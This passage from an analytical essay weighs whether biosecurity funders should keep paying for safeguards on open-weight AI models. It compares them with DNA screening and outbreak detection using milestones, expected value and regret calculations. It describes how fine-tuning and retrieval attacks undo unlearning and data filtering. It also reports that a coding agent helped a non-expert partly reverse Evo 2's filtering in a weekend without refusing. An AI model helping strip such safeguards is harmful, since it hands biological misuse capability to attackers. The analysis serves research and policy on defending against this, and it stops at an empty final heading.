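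Suppose the unfiltered model scores 60% and the filtered one 35%. The gap is 25 points, so the milestone fails if any attempt recovers more than a quarter of it, raising the filtered model's score above 41.25%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a score by about 3 points either way, so a 6-point rise can be distinguished from chance. In *Deep Ignorance*, the gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models was only 8.5 points, and a quarter of that would be too small to detect. The agreement should therefore require a gap of at least 20 points and treat anything smaller as inconclusive.

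A pass could also mean that the tester was incompetent. To guard against this, the tester should first try to restore the missing ability in a model protected by an unlearning method that other teams have already defeated. If the tester can't do that within the budget, the funder should ignore the pass and find another tester.

Casper and colleagues note that tampering tests require especially large amounts of computing, and they call for shared infrastructure to run them on many models. In this example, the tester's staff would probably cost more than the computing. The funder should include both costs in the original budget, or the project may reach its deadline with no money left for the test.

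The agreement should also specify what the tester will report. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed with the help of 23 experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind with that standard and found that each included useful details the others had left out. The tester can publish the scores, costs and number of attempts, and share anything that would help an attacker only with the funder and vetted researchers.

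NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a working group that separates what an evaluation examines from what its findings can establish. By that standard, a pass here would establish only that one capable team couldn't restore the ability by retraining this model with $27,000 of computing. It wouldn't cover an attacker who retrains the model and also gives it dangerous documents to read, a combination that defeated every defence tested in *Deep Ignorance*. The tester could also measure this combined attack, without counting it towards the pass mark.

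The funder should decide what will follow each result before anyone knows the score. After a pass, it might fund a test at 70 billion parameters, where the scaling of circumvention cost matters more, while a failure would end support for that method. If the agreement leaves this open, a team that fails can ask for another year, and the funder will find it hard to refuse after spending more than $700,000 on the two models.

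## How can interventions be ranked when the threat is uncertain?

Milestones can show whether a project worked, but only after funders have chosen it. Funders therefore have to compare open-weight safeguards with DNA screening or outbreak detection before any of them has results, and without knowing which attackers matter most. Several groups of experts have attempted parts of this comparison.

### Scoring by feasibility and impact

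Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, collected proposals from earlier reports and arranged them along the steps by which someone might use AI to create a biological threat. They then judged each proposal by its projected feasibility and its projected impact. Seven strategies became priorities:

- removing dangerous information from AI models, through unlearning and related techniques
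- filters on what goes into and comes out of biological design tools
- AI agents that work on biosecurity
- rewards for people who find and report safety flaws
- enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment
- better outbreak surveillance and better tracing of attacks to their source
- checks of design records and audit logs before a company makes DNA

Information removal accounts for five of the twelve individual measures in the seven strategies, more than any other item. This supports open-weight safeguards less than it seems to. Developers can also apply unlearning to closed models, where they control any further training. The ranking also sets priorities for development, so a technique can be included because it would be valuable if it worked. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning restored most of the biology knowledge that unlearning had suppressed.

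Projections like these go out of date quickly. Dettman and colleagues released a working paper with seven priority strategies in September 2025, before anyone had published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with model size. A team scoring the same options today would have much more evidence.

Scores for feasibility and impact are also awkward to combine. Suppose one measure scores 5 out of 5 for feasibility and 1 for impact, while another scores 2 and 3. Adding the scores puts the easier measure ahead by 6 to 5, but multiplying them puts the harder one ahead by the same margin. Neither method is obviously right, because the scores have no units, and a 4 for impact needn't mean twice as many lives saved as a 2.

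Funders also need to know what each intervention costs. Enforcing an existing rule and building a national surveillance network might both be feasible and effective, but one could cost a hundred times as much as the other. Because the framework traces how a threat is created, it is also a poor guide to measures that work after release. Respirators, clean air and vaccines don't appear among the seven strategies, but their absence doesn't mean they ranked lower in a fair comparison.

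Asking more experts helps only partly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures against four kinds of AI risk. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) used a Delphi study with 24 experts, a method in which people typically rate the options, see a summary of the group's answers, and then rate them again. This can spread good arguments, but it can also pull ratings towards the middle for no good reason. In Parry and colleagues' study, forecasters' estimates of outbreak risk converged after they learned both the laboratory trial's result and one another's forecasts, so it is hard to tell how much of the convergence came from the evidence.

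### Forecasts with and without protection

A forecast of how much a measure would reduce the risk is more useful than a score out of 5, because a funder can multiply it by the number of deaths at stake and divide by the measure's cost. The best-known forecasts of this kind come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which it summarises in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in various scenarios.

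| Scenario | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| An AI model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The protections in the last row remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or about 89%. If every epidemic killed the minimum of 100,000 people, this reduction would prevent 850 expected deaths a year.

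This result is encouraging for biosecurity in general, but it provides almost no support for open-weight safeguards. The package's AI measures required the most advanced models to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. The experts were therefore judging a world without frontier open-weight models. The 0.4% also covers the AI measures and DNA screening together, so a funder can't use it to determine how much each contributed.

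There is another reason to treat these numbers cautiously. Most of the experts thought that AI wouldn't match the top virology team until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the forecasts implied that the risk was by then about 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The two groups may have had different views, or a test result may sound more alarming as a hypothetical than after it has happened. If the second explanation is right, the forecast benefit of the protections is probably too large as well.

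The median also doesn't show how widely forecasters disagreed. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or below and another quarter put it at 1% or above, a 200-fold gap. Funders shouldn't assume that virologists make the most accurate forecasts. The generalist forecasters predicted success rates of 8% and 16% for the trial's two groups, much closer to the actual results than the virologists' guesses, although the samples were small.

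### Expected value

The standard way to use such forecasts is to multiply the value of an option in each possible situation by the probability of that situation, then add the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* applies the same reasoning to the size of the threat. It considers a case where AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion in damage. Six subject experts and five expert forecasters reviewed the estimate and reached similar medians, all with high uncertainty.

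The total is within a factor of about three of the 30,000 deaths a year implied by Greenblatt's guess about open-weight models, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Greenblatt assumed that an epidemic would kill 30 million people, while GovAI's figures imply an average of around 2 million, but his added probability was only about a fifth of GovAI's. Similar estimates of expected deaths can therefore rest on very different assumptions about how likely epidemics are and how many people they kill.

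Older estimates are just as uncertain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) started with an estimated 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens would cause a pandemic. It doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to include research in other countries, which gave a fiftyfold range of 0.016% to 0.8%.

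Uncertainty about the overall level of danger matters a lot when a funder compares biosecurity with malaria nets, but much less when the funder ranks biosecurity measures against each other. If attacks of every kind are ten times less likely than people thought, every measure prevents a tenth as many deaths from attacks, and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the funder changes the relative weight given to attacks by novices, skilled groups and states.

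The following example uses invented numbers to show how. Each entry is the harm averted, in arbitrary points, by spending $10 million on one option if a given type of attacker turns out to be the main threat.

| Option | Novices | Skilled groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight safeguards | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Synthesis screening | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Detection and response | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the funder thinks there is a 50% chance that novices are the main threat, 30% that skilled groups are, and 20% that states are. Safeguards are then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.3 points. The same calculation gives 6.5 for screening and 6.2 for detection and response, so screening ranks first by a narrow margin.

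| Probability of novices, skilled groups, states | Safeguards | Screening | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 6.3 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | **8.6** | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 2.8 | 4.0 | **5.8** |

Any of the options can rank first, depending on which of these three views the funder holds, and reasonable people could hold any of them. But the funder doesn't need exact probabilities. With these points, safeguards beat screening whenever novices are more than twice as likely as skilled groups to be the main threat. The likelihood that states are the main threat doesn't affect this comparison, because neither option addresses them. It is much easier to debate whether the ratio is above two to one than whether a probability is 50% or 55%.

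Detection also helps against natural outbreaks, an advantage the table leaves out. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams finds that biorisk experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) differed least about natural pathogens. Their median forecasts for a natural catastrophe were 0.85% and 1%. This part of detection's value therefore depends less on whose forecasts the funder trusts.

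### Smallest worst-case regret

A funder who doesn't trust any of the probabilities can instead try to limit the worst mistake. An option's regret in a given situation is how much less it achieves than the best option would have. The funder finds each option's largest regret across the possible situations, then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if novices | Regret if skilled groups | Regret if states | Largest regret |
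|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight safeguards | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Synthesis screening | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Detection and response | 5 | 0 | 0 | **5** |

Detection and response ranks first because it is useful against every type of attacker. A funder who chose it would miss out on 5 points if novices turned out to be the main threat, while a funder who chose either of the other two would miss out on 6 if they faced a state.

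This rule favors options that hold up across different threats, but it gives a very unlikely situation as much influence as a likely one. Even if the chance of a state attack were one in a million, the rule would reject screening because screening gives up 6 points in that case.

Adding an option can also change the ranking. If a fourth project were worth 14 points against novices and nothing against anyone else, the largest regret for detection would rise to 7, while the other three options would each have a largest regret of 6. Detection would drop from first place to last, although nothing about it had changed. The rule is therefore useful for finding an option's worst gap but is a poor basis for choosing by itself.

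### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Both rules need estimates of what the next $10 million would achieve. A method popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, splits that estimate into three parts:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in spending) × (percentage increase in spending ÷ extra dollar)

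The three parts are importance, tractability and neglectedness. If the quantities are real estimates, most of them cancel, leaving good done per dollar. This makes the framework a way to fill in the table, not really a rival to expected value.

In another invented example, field A spends $5 million a year, solving its whole problem would be worth 100 points, and doubling its budget would solve 5% of the problem. Field B spends $50 million a year, solving its whole problem would be worth 200 points, and doubling its budget would solve 10%. An extra $5 million would double field A's budget, which is worth 5 points. The same amount would increase field B's budget by only a tenth. If progress is proportional to spending, that would solve 1% of field B's problem, which is worth 2 points. The extra money is better spent on field A, even though its problem is less important and harder to solve.

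The answer would change if doubling field A's budget solved less than 2% of its problem. At 1%, for example, the grant would be worth only 1 point. Kim and the 2026 essay disagree in roughly this way. Kim's case rests on neglectedness and the essay's on tractability, and both could be right about their part of the formula.

People often use the three parts more loosely, scoring each out of 10. This brings back the problems with Dettman and colleagues' criteria. It also invites double counting, since a field can look intractable because few people have worked on it. For open-weight safeguards, a funder can only guess at neglectedness, because nobody has a total for current spending.

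### The value of finding out

Sometimes a funder's best next grant is for a study that helps it decide which other grants to make. The study's value of information is the difference between what the funder can expect to achieve with the results and without them. By this measure, a study that couldn't change the funder's decision has no value.

In the main example, safeguards scored 12 against novices. That score could be an average of two possibilities. The true score is 26 if tamper resistance increases steeply enough with model size, and 6 if it doesn't. If the funder puts the chances at 30% and 70%, the average is still 12 and screening still looks best.

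| What the study finds | Probability | Safeguards | Screening | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance scales well | 30% | 13.3 | 6.5 | Safeguards |
| Resistance scales badly | 70% | 3.3 | 6.5 | Screening |

If the funder learns the answer before choosing, it can expect 0.3 × 13.3 + 0.7 × 6.5 = 8.54 points, compared with 6.5 for choosing screening now. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 2.04 points. If the funder has only $10 million and must pay for the study out of it, the study is worth buying for up to about $2.4 million, because the remaining $7.6 million would then achieve the same 6.5 points on average.

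This limit is in the range of what real experiments cost. The pair of 30-billion-parameter models in the milestone example would cost around $720,000, and a pair of 70-billion-parameter models trained on proportionally more data would cost about $3.9 million. With these invented scores, a funder with $10 million could justify only the smaller experiment, while a funder with $20 million could justify either, as long as returns don't diminish.

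A real study won't settle the question completely. If it had an 80% chance of giving the right answer in either case, it would be worth 1.18 points instead of 2.04, and the most a funder with $10 million should pay for it would fall to about $1.5 million. A result from a 30-billion-parameter model might well be that unreliable as a guide to a model twenty times as large.

The same calculation shows that a study isn't worth paying for if no result would change the funder's choice. Suppose the study could reveal only whether the score was 8 or 12. Safeguards would then be worth 4.3 or 6.3 points, both less than screening, so the funder would choose screening either way.

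Splitting one situation into two also changes the worst-case regret. Once a score of 26 is possible, the funder could miss 16 points by choosing screening and 19 by choosing detection, but still at most 6 by choosing safeguards. Minimising worst-case regret now favours safeguards instead of detection, even though the expected values are the same. A funder who uses this rule should scrutinise how the possibilities in the table were chosen, because whoever chooses them can change which option the rule favours.

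Learning who the attackers are would be worth a little more. If the funder could find out for certain before choosing, the expected total would be 0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.7, a gain of 2.2 points. No study can provide that certainty, but a laboratory trial can change the funder's estimates of the probabilities. After the $1.9 million Active Site trial, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Whether the trial was worth the money depends on what funders did next. Lowering every risk by a third wouldn't reorder the options in the example. But if the funder moved 10 percentage points of probability from novices to states, detection would beat screening by 6.1 to 5.5.

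An attack could come before research is finished. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that many of the experts it consulted were confident that meaningful risk reduction is already achievable, although they found AI's contribution hard to quantify. A funder can therefore support the intervention that currently ranks highest while research continues, and hold back only the money whose best use depends on the results.

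It helps to agree in advance how each possible finding would change the ranking. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Paris whose participants favoured "if–then" rules, which tie a measurable trigger to a response chosen beforehand. They saw these rules as a way to act in time even when nobody can fully quantify the risk. For example, a funder might commit reserved money to safeguards if the cost of undoing them grows faster than the square of model size, for models of up to 70 billion parameters, and to screening otherwise.

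### When to split the budget

The example so far assumes that the tenth million does as much good as the first. In practice, funders usually support the best teams and the easiest improvements early. Suppose the funder has $30 million, and each further $10 million spent on the same option achieves half as much as the previous $10 million.

| Allocation of $30 million | If returns stay constant | If returns halve each time |
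|---|---|---|
| All to screening | 19.5 | 11.4 |
| $10 million to each option | 19.0 | 19.0 |

Splitting the money loses half a point if returns stay constant and gains more than 7 points if returns halve. An even split is best once the second $10 million achieves about 5% less than the first. When the leading options are this close, even slightly diminishing returns can justify splitting the money.

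The split doesn't have to be equal. With the probabilities that favour detection (20%, 40% and 40%), the first $10 million should go to detection (5.8 points) and the second to screening (4.0). For the third, more detection (2.9) and a first grant for safeguards (2.8) are almost equally good.

#### Layers

The other common reason to split is that different measures can reinforce each other. Guerra described RAND's nine measures to Axios as a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also recommends safeguards at several steps to reduce biological harm from various sources, including AI. This advice combines two opposing effects.

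When an attacker has to pass several barriers in a row, each barrier makes the others less valuable. For example, if two barriers each stop half of the people who reach them, either one alone would stop 50 out of 100 would-be attackers. With both in place, the second stops 25, because only 50 people reach it. The second barrier may still be well worth having, but a funder who credits it with stopping 50 is counting 25 attackers twice.

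Detection and response, by contrast, make each other more valuable. Suppose a warning system catches 60% of outbreaks in time, and a stockpile prevents 10 points of harm if workers get a warning and none if they don't. Each is worth nothing alone, since the warning only helps if someone can act on it, but together they prevent 6 points of harm on average. Funders should therefore evaluate such measures as a single project instead of ranking them separately, which is why detection and response share a row in the example.

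Protections on open-weight models follow a third pattern, because an attacker needs only one good model without them. A small grant to one developer could therefore look worthless, while an agreement among all the leading developers would achieve a lot for its cost. The same applies to DNA screening, because an attacker needs only one provider that doesn't screen.

This assumes that the barriers fail independently. In the example with 100 attackers, 25 get past both barriers if success at one doesn't affect success at the other. But if the same 50 people can beat both, the second barrier stops nobody. This is a realistic worry. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) warns that altered open models and AI-designed sequences create gaps that no single measure can close, and someone skilled enough to exploit one gap may be able to exploit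 the other.

CSIS singles out safeguards on AI models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two critical choke points, which is sensible for its subject, bioterrorism. In the example, though, a funder who spent everything on those two would have no protection against an attack by a state. It is often best to pair a measure with one that fails for a different reason. Respirators, for example, work even if the attacker has beaten every AI safeguard and DNA synthesis screen. To choose such pairs, a funder needs to know how each measure could fail. Participants in a January 2026 RAND workshop recorded this, along with what each measure depended on, while drawing up a portfolio.

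#### When to pick a winner

Some projects need a minimum amount of money to work. Half the cost of the two 30-billion-parameter models would pay for only one model, with nothing to compare it with, and a detection network that samples too few people will miss an outbreak until it is large. Splitting a budget across several projects can therefore leave each of them too small to work.

A small funder also has less reason to diversify than the field as a whole. If others already spend $100 million on an option, another $1 million barely affects its returns, so a funder with $1 million should spend it all on whichever option looks best at the margin. The field can still be diversified if funders choose different options, but not if they all use the same table to choose. If ten funders each scored screening at 6.5 and the next-best option at 6.3, and gave everything to screening, the last of them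 would be funding the least promising screening projects while good safeguards and detection projects went unfunded. Each funder therefore needs to know what the others plan to support, as well as what they funded last year.

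## Should resources move away from open-weight safeguards?

There may be little money to move. If grantmakers spent $5 million a year on open-weight safeguards, an illustrative figure, redirecting one year's spending would add less than 4% to the UK lab's £100 million of public money. The bigger decision is whether the field of open-weight safeguards should grow and researchers should build careers in it.

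The 2026 essay argues that work on open-weight safeguards probably shouldn't grow unless tamper resistance scales well or someone finds a different kind of safeguard. Kim wanted more money for this work. Many of the arguments on both sides hold only for some models and attackers.

### The case for moving

The simplest reason to move resources away from open-weight safeguards is that the best published one is cheap to undo. The longest attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models costs perhaps $50 to $200. This is a very good reason not to rely on such safeguards today, but a weaker reason to stop research, because a grant pays for the next method. However, that method would have to be more than a hundred times as expensive to undo to keep out an attacker with $10,000 for three years, even if attacks became cheaper only through better hardware.

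The benefit of safeguard research is also limited, since nobody will pay more to remove a safeguard than to train an equivalent model. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The cost would then have fallen by a factor of about 1.8 a year, which is between the essay's slow and fast rates.

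The data behind AlphaFold 2 cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect, but anyone can download it, so it doesn't hold an attacker back. If a dangerous ability depended on unpublished data, cheaper computing alone wouldn't let an attacker reproduce that ability. The falling ceiling is therefore a serious problem for small biological models trained on public data, but a less serious one for the largest text models or for abilities that need private data.

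The essay also warns that a safeguard that takes two years to develop could be obsolete by the time it is ready. That may be true for Evo 2, but a developer would put it on new models. Righetti and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train leading biological models grows two- to fourfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware, the cost of training one would multiply by 1.4 to 2.9 each year. Starting from Evo 2's $10 million, it would reach $20 million to $82 million in two years, so a safeguard on that model would start with a higher ceiling.

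Slow research creates another problem that is harder to avoid. Every capable open-weight model that developers release before a safeguard is ready stays available without it, so the safeguard can withhold only the abilities that those earlier models lack.

A safeguard that costs little to undo might still stop people who don't know how to retrain a model, but AI agents are making that knowledge less necessary. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a commercial coding agent to partly undo the data filtering in Evo 2. It took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Black, who has the relevant expertise, had earlier spent several weeks on similar work.

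The comparison isn't quite fair, because Lukosiute could use training code that came out after Black's attempt. The altered model's improvement on viruses outside its training data was also not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues think the risk from this model is low, since other public models already do better at some of the tasks most relevant to misuse. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on fine-tuning being difficult. Companies could train their coding agents to recognise and refuse such work, but this would help only until people can download an equally capable agent.

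Attackers who can do laboratory work can probably also pay for computing. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make an anthrax weapon in 1993, had money and motivation but, as Kim recounts in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), lacked expertise and used the wrong strain. A capable AI model might have helped the cult, and a $10,000 computing bill would not have stopped it. Safeguards that only raise the cost of an attack to that level would therefore not stop a group with Aum Shinrikyo's resources, though they might still stop people with less money or persistence.

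### When one developer declines

A safeguard, however effective, protects only the models whose developers use it. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable safety evaluations. Kim adds that the best open-weight models are Chinese, while leading Western companies increasingly keep their best models closed. A safeguard adopted only by Western developers might therefore miss the models that matter most.

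Voluntary promises have a poor record in AI biosecurity. According to Righetti and colleagues, more than 100 researchers endorsed testing biological models for safety before release, but developers did so for fewer than 2.5% of releases. Many of the untested models may be harmless, but the figure gives little reason to expect developers to adopt a new safeguard just because it exists.

Universal adoption becomes less likely as the number of developers grows. If each of five developers is 90% likely to adopt a safeguard, and they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 59%. With ten developers, it is 35%.

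Safeguards can still help if one developer refuses to adopt them. If that developer is six months behind the others, the others' safeguards still keep the newest abilities from attackers for about six months. Developers may also influence one another to adopt a safeguard, especially when it is inexpensive and removes nothing they want to sell.

Filtering comes closest to meeting those conditions. In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They said competitors could share filters for weapons-related text, because filters are easy to exchange and no developer benefits from training on that text. The contributors included people from Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI, which have all published open-weight models. Their attendance doesn't commit those companies to anything, and the group warned that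 better methods aren't enough without stronger incentives to use them. Gomes likewise argues that legal measures can give companies financial reasons to act that technical safeguards alone don't provide.

Moving money to DNA screening would run into the same problem, since an attacker can look for a provider that doesn't screen. Moving it to outbreak detection or protective equipment would avoid it, because neither depends on AI developers.

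### The case for staying or spending more

Kim's *The Open-Weight Problem* (March 2026) argues that open-weight models are neglected and deserve at least as much attention as the safeguards on closed models. It therefore calls for more funding for methods that act during pretraining.

The priorities agreed in Singapore give her some support. For open-weight models, they include filtering training data, which the group considers the hardest safeguard to remove after release, along with tamper-resistant unlearning and tests of what a model can do after deliberate retraining. But the group also made society's resilience to misuse one of its four main research areas for the first time, partly because prevention is unreliable once weights are public. Its list is good evidence that experts want both kinds of work, but because the group didn't compare costs, the list doesn't show which kind should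 get additional funding.

In later forum comments, Kim urges individual donors to fund lobbying instead of research, writing that AI safety research charities are "flush with money" while lobbying organisations are short of it. This advice and her March call for research can both be right if open-weight safeguards are neglected within a well-funded field. But an individual donor who followed the later advice wouldn't fund that research.

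Her case also depends much more on filtering than on alignment pretraining, the other method she recommends. Adding texts about well-behaved AI cut a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and adding them only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. These texts may make a model behave better by default, but the result doesn't show that they would stop someone from retraining the model to help with an attack.

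#### What filtering offers

Filtering takes little compute, equivalent to less than 1% of the training compute in *Deep Ignorance*. It could also be useful in closed models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and a complete one to vetted users. The company could make the complete model by training the filtered one on the missing material, instead of starting from scratch.

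They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about. Models trained with token filtering refused medical questions at twice the rate of unfiltered models, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Research on token filtering could therefore be useful outside open models, even if attackers can always restore the filtered knowledge to an open model. Tamper-resistance training has fewer uses outside open models, so funding it is riskier.

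Supporters can also point to how quickly the field has improved. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a *Deep Ignorance* researcher says that filtering made models about ten times as resistant as earlier methods did. But even after two more improvements of that size, undoing a safeguard on a 7-billion-parameter model would still cost $20,000 or less, which is below the $27,000 needed if only hardware improves.

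One large improvement is weak evidence that more will follow, and other researchers now dispute that improvement. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that a model that lacks knowledge won't necessarily be slow to relearn it. In their tests, the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model lost much of its advantage under different attack conditions. Their runs were short, and they did only three for each setting. The filtered model still scored 54% on questions outside its training set, compared with 60% for the unfiltered one, though that gap could be due to chance. The dispute is too new to settle, but funders shouldn't pay for more filtering because of the tenfold figure until it is resolved.

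#### Stopping people who make little effort

A removable safeguard can still be worth having if it puts off people who wouldn't bother to remove it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, sets out when this is so. Leaving aside any difference in other benefits and in irreversible losses, a safeguard is worthwhile if

δ × m > β × f × d

where δ is the share of opportunistic misuse it deters and m is the yearly harm from that misuse. On the other side, β × d is the yearly value of defensive work done with the model, and f is the share of that value lost because the safeguard gets in the way.

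Suppose opportunistic misuse would cause 100 units of harm a year, and defensive work provides 1,000 units of benefit. A safeguard that deters 30% of the misuse prevents 30 units of harm. If it also reduces the value of defensive work by 2%, the loss is 20 units, so the safeguard is worthwhile. If it deters only 10% of the misuse, it prevents 10 units of harm for the same loss, and does more harm than good.

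The share of people deterred by safeguards depends heavily on how easy it is to find an altered copy of the model. Transformer reports that thousands of "uncensored" versions of open-weight models are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many people lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, but they can download one of these copies instead. Filtering has an advantage over refusal training because whoever publishes the altered copy must first teach the model the subject that was filtered out.

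#### Buying time

A safeguard that eventually fails can still be valuable if it delays the danger. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Greenblatt expects better DNA screening and other defences to reduce the danger from open models, and much stronger biodefence to remove it. He guesses that the danger amounts to 30,000 expected deaths a year, so a safeguard that postponed all of it by one year would prevent 30,000 expected deaths. If other defences had already halved the risk, the same delay would prevent 15,000.

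Delay is therefore most valuable before other defences are ready. This favours safeguards developers can use now, such as filtering, over research that might produce something better in five years. A funder also shouldn't take money from DNA screening or detection to pay for the delay, because the danger would then be just as large when the delay ended.

The last argument for keeping resources in open-weight safeguards is that protections on closed models lose much of their value once a similar open model appears. Kim put the average lag at about three months, and the Singapore group gave a range of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A company could spend heavily on filters and account checks and still delay access to a dangerous ability by less than a year. This is a good reason to do something about open models, but it doesn't favor safeguards over detection, vaccines and protective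 equipment, which also keep working after open models catch up.

### Positions in between

#### Measure first

According to the essay, the whole strategy depends on whether tamper resistance grows with model size. A funder could therefore pay for measurements on larger models, for perhaps $720,000 to $3.9 million in computing, and delay any other grant for safeguards until the results are in.

If the conditions of an attack can change which model looks more resistant, as the findings of Rosati and colleagues suggest, they could also change how resistance appears to vary with model size. Testers would have to try several kinds of attack on every model and use the successful one that required the fewest resources. Otherwise, the study might measure the weakness of the attack rather than the resistance of the model.

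#### Protect only the largest models

Small models are cheap to copy, so the essay suggests concentrating on large ones if resistance scales well. This makes sense for text models but is riskier for biological models, which may be dangerous even when small. To show how little effort some of them take to build, Righetti and colleagues cite Boltz-1, an open model that three graduate students built in four months and that matches the accuracy of the protein model AlphaFold 3. A policy that covered only large models would need another safeguard for small specialised ones, such as controls on their training data.

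#### Drop methods that scale badly

Under the essay's criterion, a safeguard would get low priority if the effort needed to remove it grows no faster than model size. That would count against document filtering, where removal effort grew roughly as model size to the power 0.9, and in favour of DETER, where the exponent was 1.8. Both exponents come from models with at most about a billion parameters, so they are weak evidence for abandoning a method.

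A bad result would also be a better reason to stop researching a method than to stop using it. Document filtering, for example, might deserve no further grants and still be worth using for every new model, because it requires little of the developer.

#### Look for safeguards that don't rely on cost

A funder could support only safeguards that cheaper computing wouldn't defeat. This rules out most current work, and one idea that would remain, encrypting a model's parameters, is unproven at frontier scale. Encryption would also prevent unauthorised users from running the model at all, which unlearning would not. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that even successful unlearning isn't enough for models that learn well from their prompts, since a user can supply the missing knowledge.

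Managed access is much closer to practical use. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes matching access to each tool's level of risk, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and ways of checking them. Managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. But people can't study or adapt a model as freely if they can use it only through the developer's servers, and if the developer gives vetted users the weights, any one of them could leak a copy.

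### Why the answer depends on who is deciding

*Beyond the Binary* groups funders with AI developers because both make new systems possible. But a funder can move a grant to outbreak detection next year, while a developer mainly decides what to publish and how.

#### Funders

The case for moving resources applies most directly to funders, because they have the most freedom to move. They need only believe that another grant would do more good, even if safeguards have some value. They can also keep funding a small amount of safeguards work. A funder with $20 million might pay for one scaling study, set aside some money in case the result is good, and spend the rest on defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

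#### Researchers

Funders may have reason to move money out of open-weight safeguards even if the researchers already working on them should stay. Suppose an experienced safeguard researcher does 10 units of good a year but would do only 5 after switching to outbreak detection, where an experienced specialist does 20. A funder who can pay only one salary should hire the detection specialist. The safeguard researcher should still stay in the field if someone else will pay for the work.

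If nobody will, researchers working on these safeguards could move to related work that uses the same skills. The Singapore group notes that developers rarely test how dangerous an open model could become after malicious retraining. Righetti and colleagues want tests of whether coding agents help people modify or build dangerous biological models, and say AI tools could help DNA providers recognise new designs. Moving into any of these areas would discard much less of a researcher's experience than moving into wastewater sampling. A student who hasn't specialised yet has less to lose by switching, so should give more weight to the arguments for moving.

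#### Developers

The comparison with outbreak detection hardly matters for a company about to publish a text model, because dropping the data filter would save it very little and nobody would spend the savings on wastewater sampling. The company should therefore filter its data even if research on filtering no longer deserves grants, unless filtering makes the model less useful or makes the company complacent enough to skip other precautions. *Beyond the Binary* goes further, arguing that developers who choose to publish weights should treat investment in safeguards as part of that commitment.

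Developers of powerful biological models have a harder choice because filtering protects these models less. Righetti and colleagues advise them to verify users rather than rely on filtering alone, which in practice means giving up unrestricted downloads for some models. Most biological models pose little danger, so restricting their downloads would sacrifice a lot of access for very little safety.

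#### Governments

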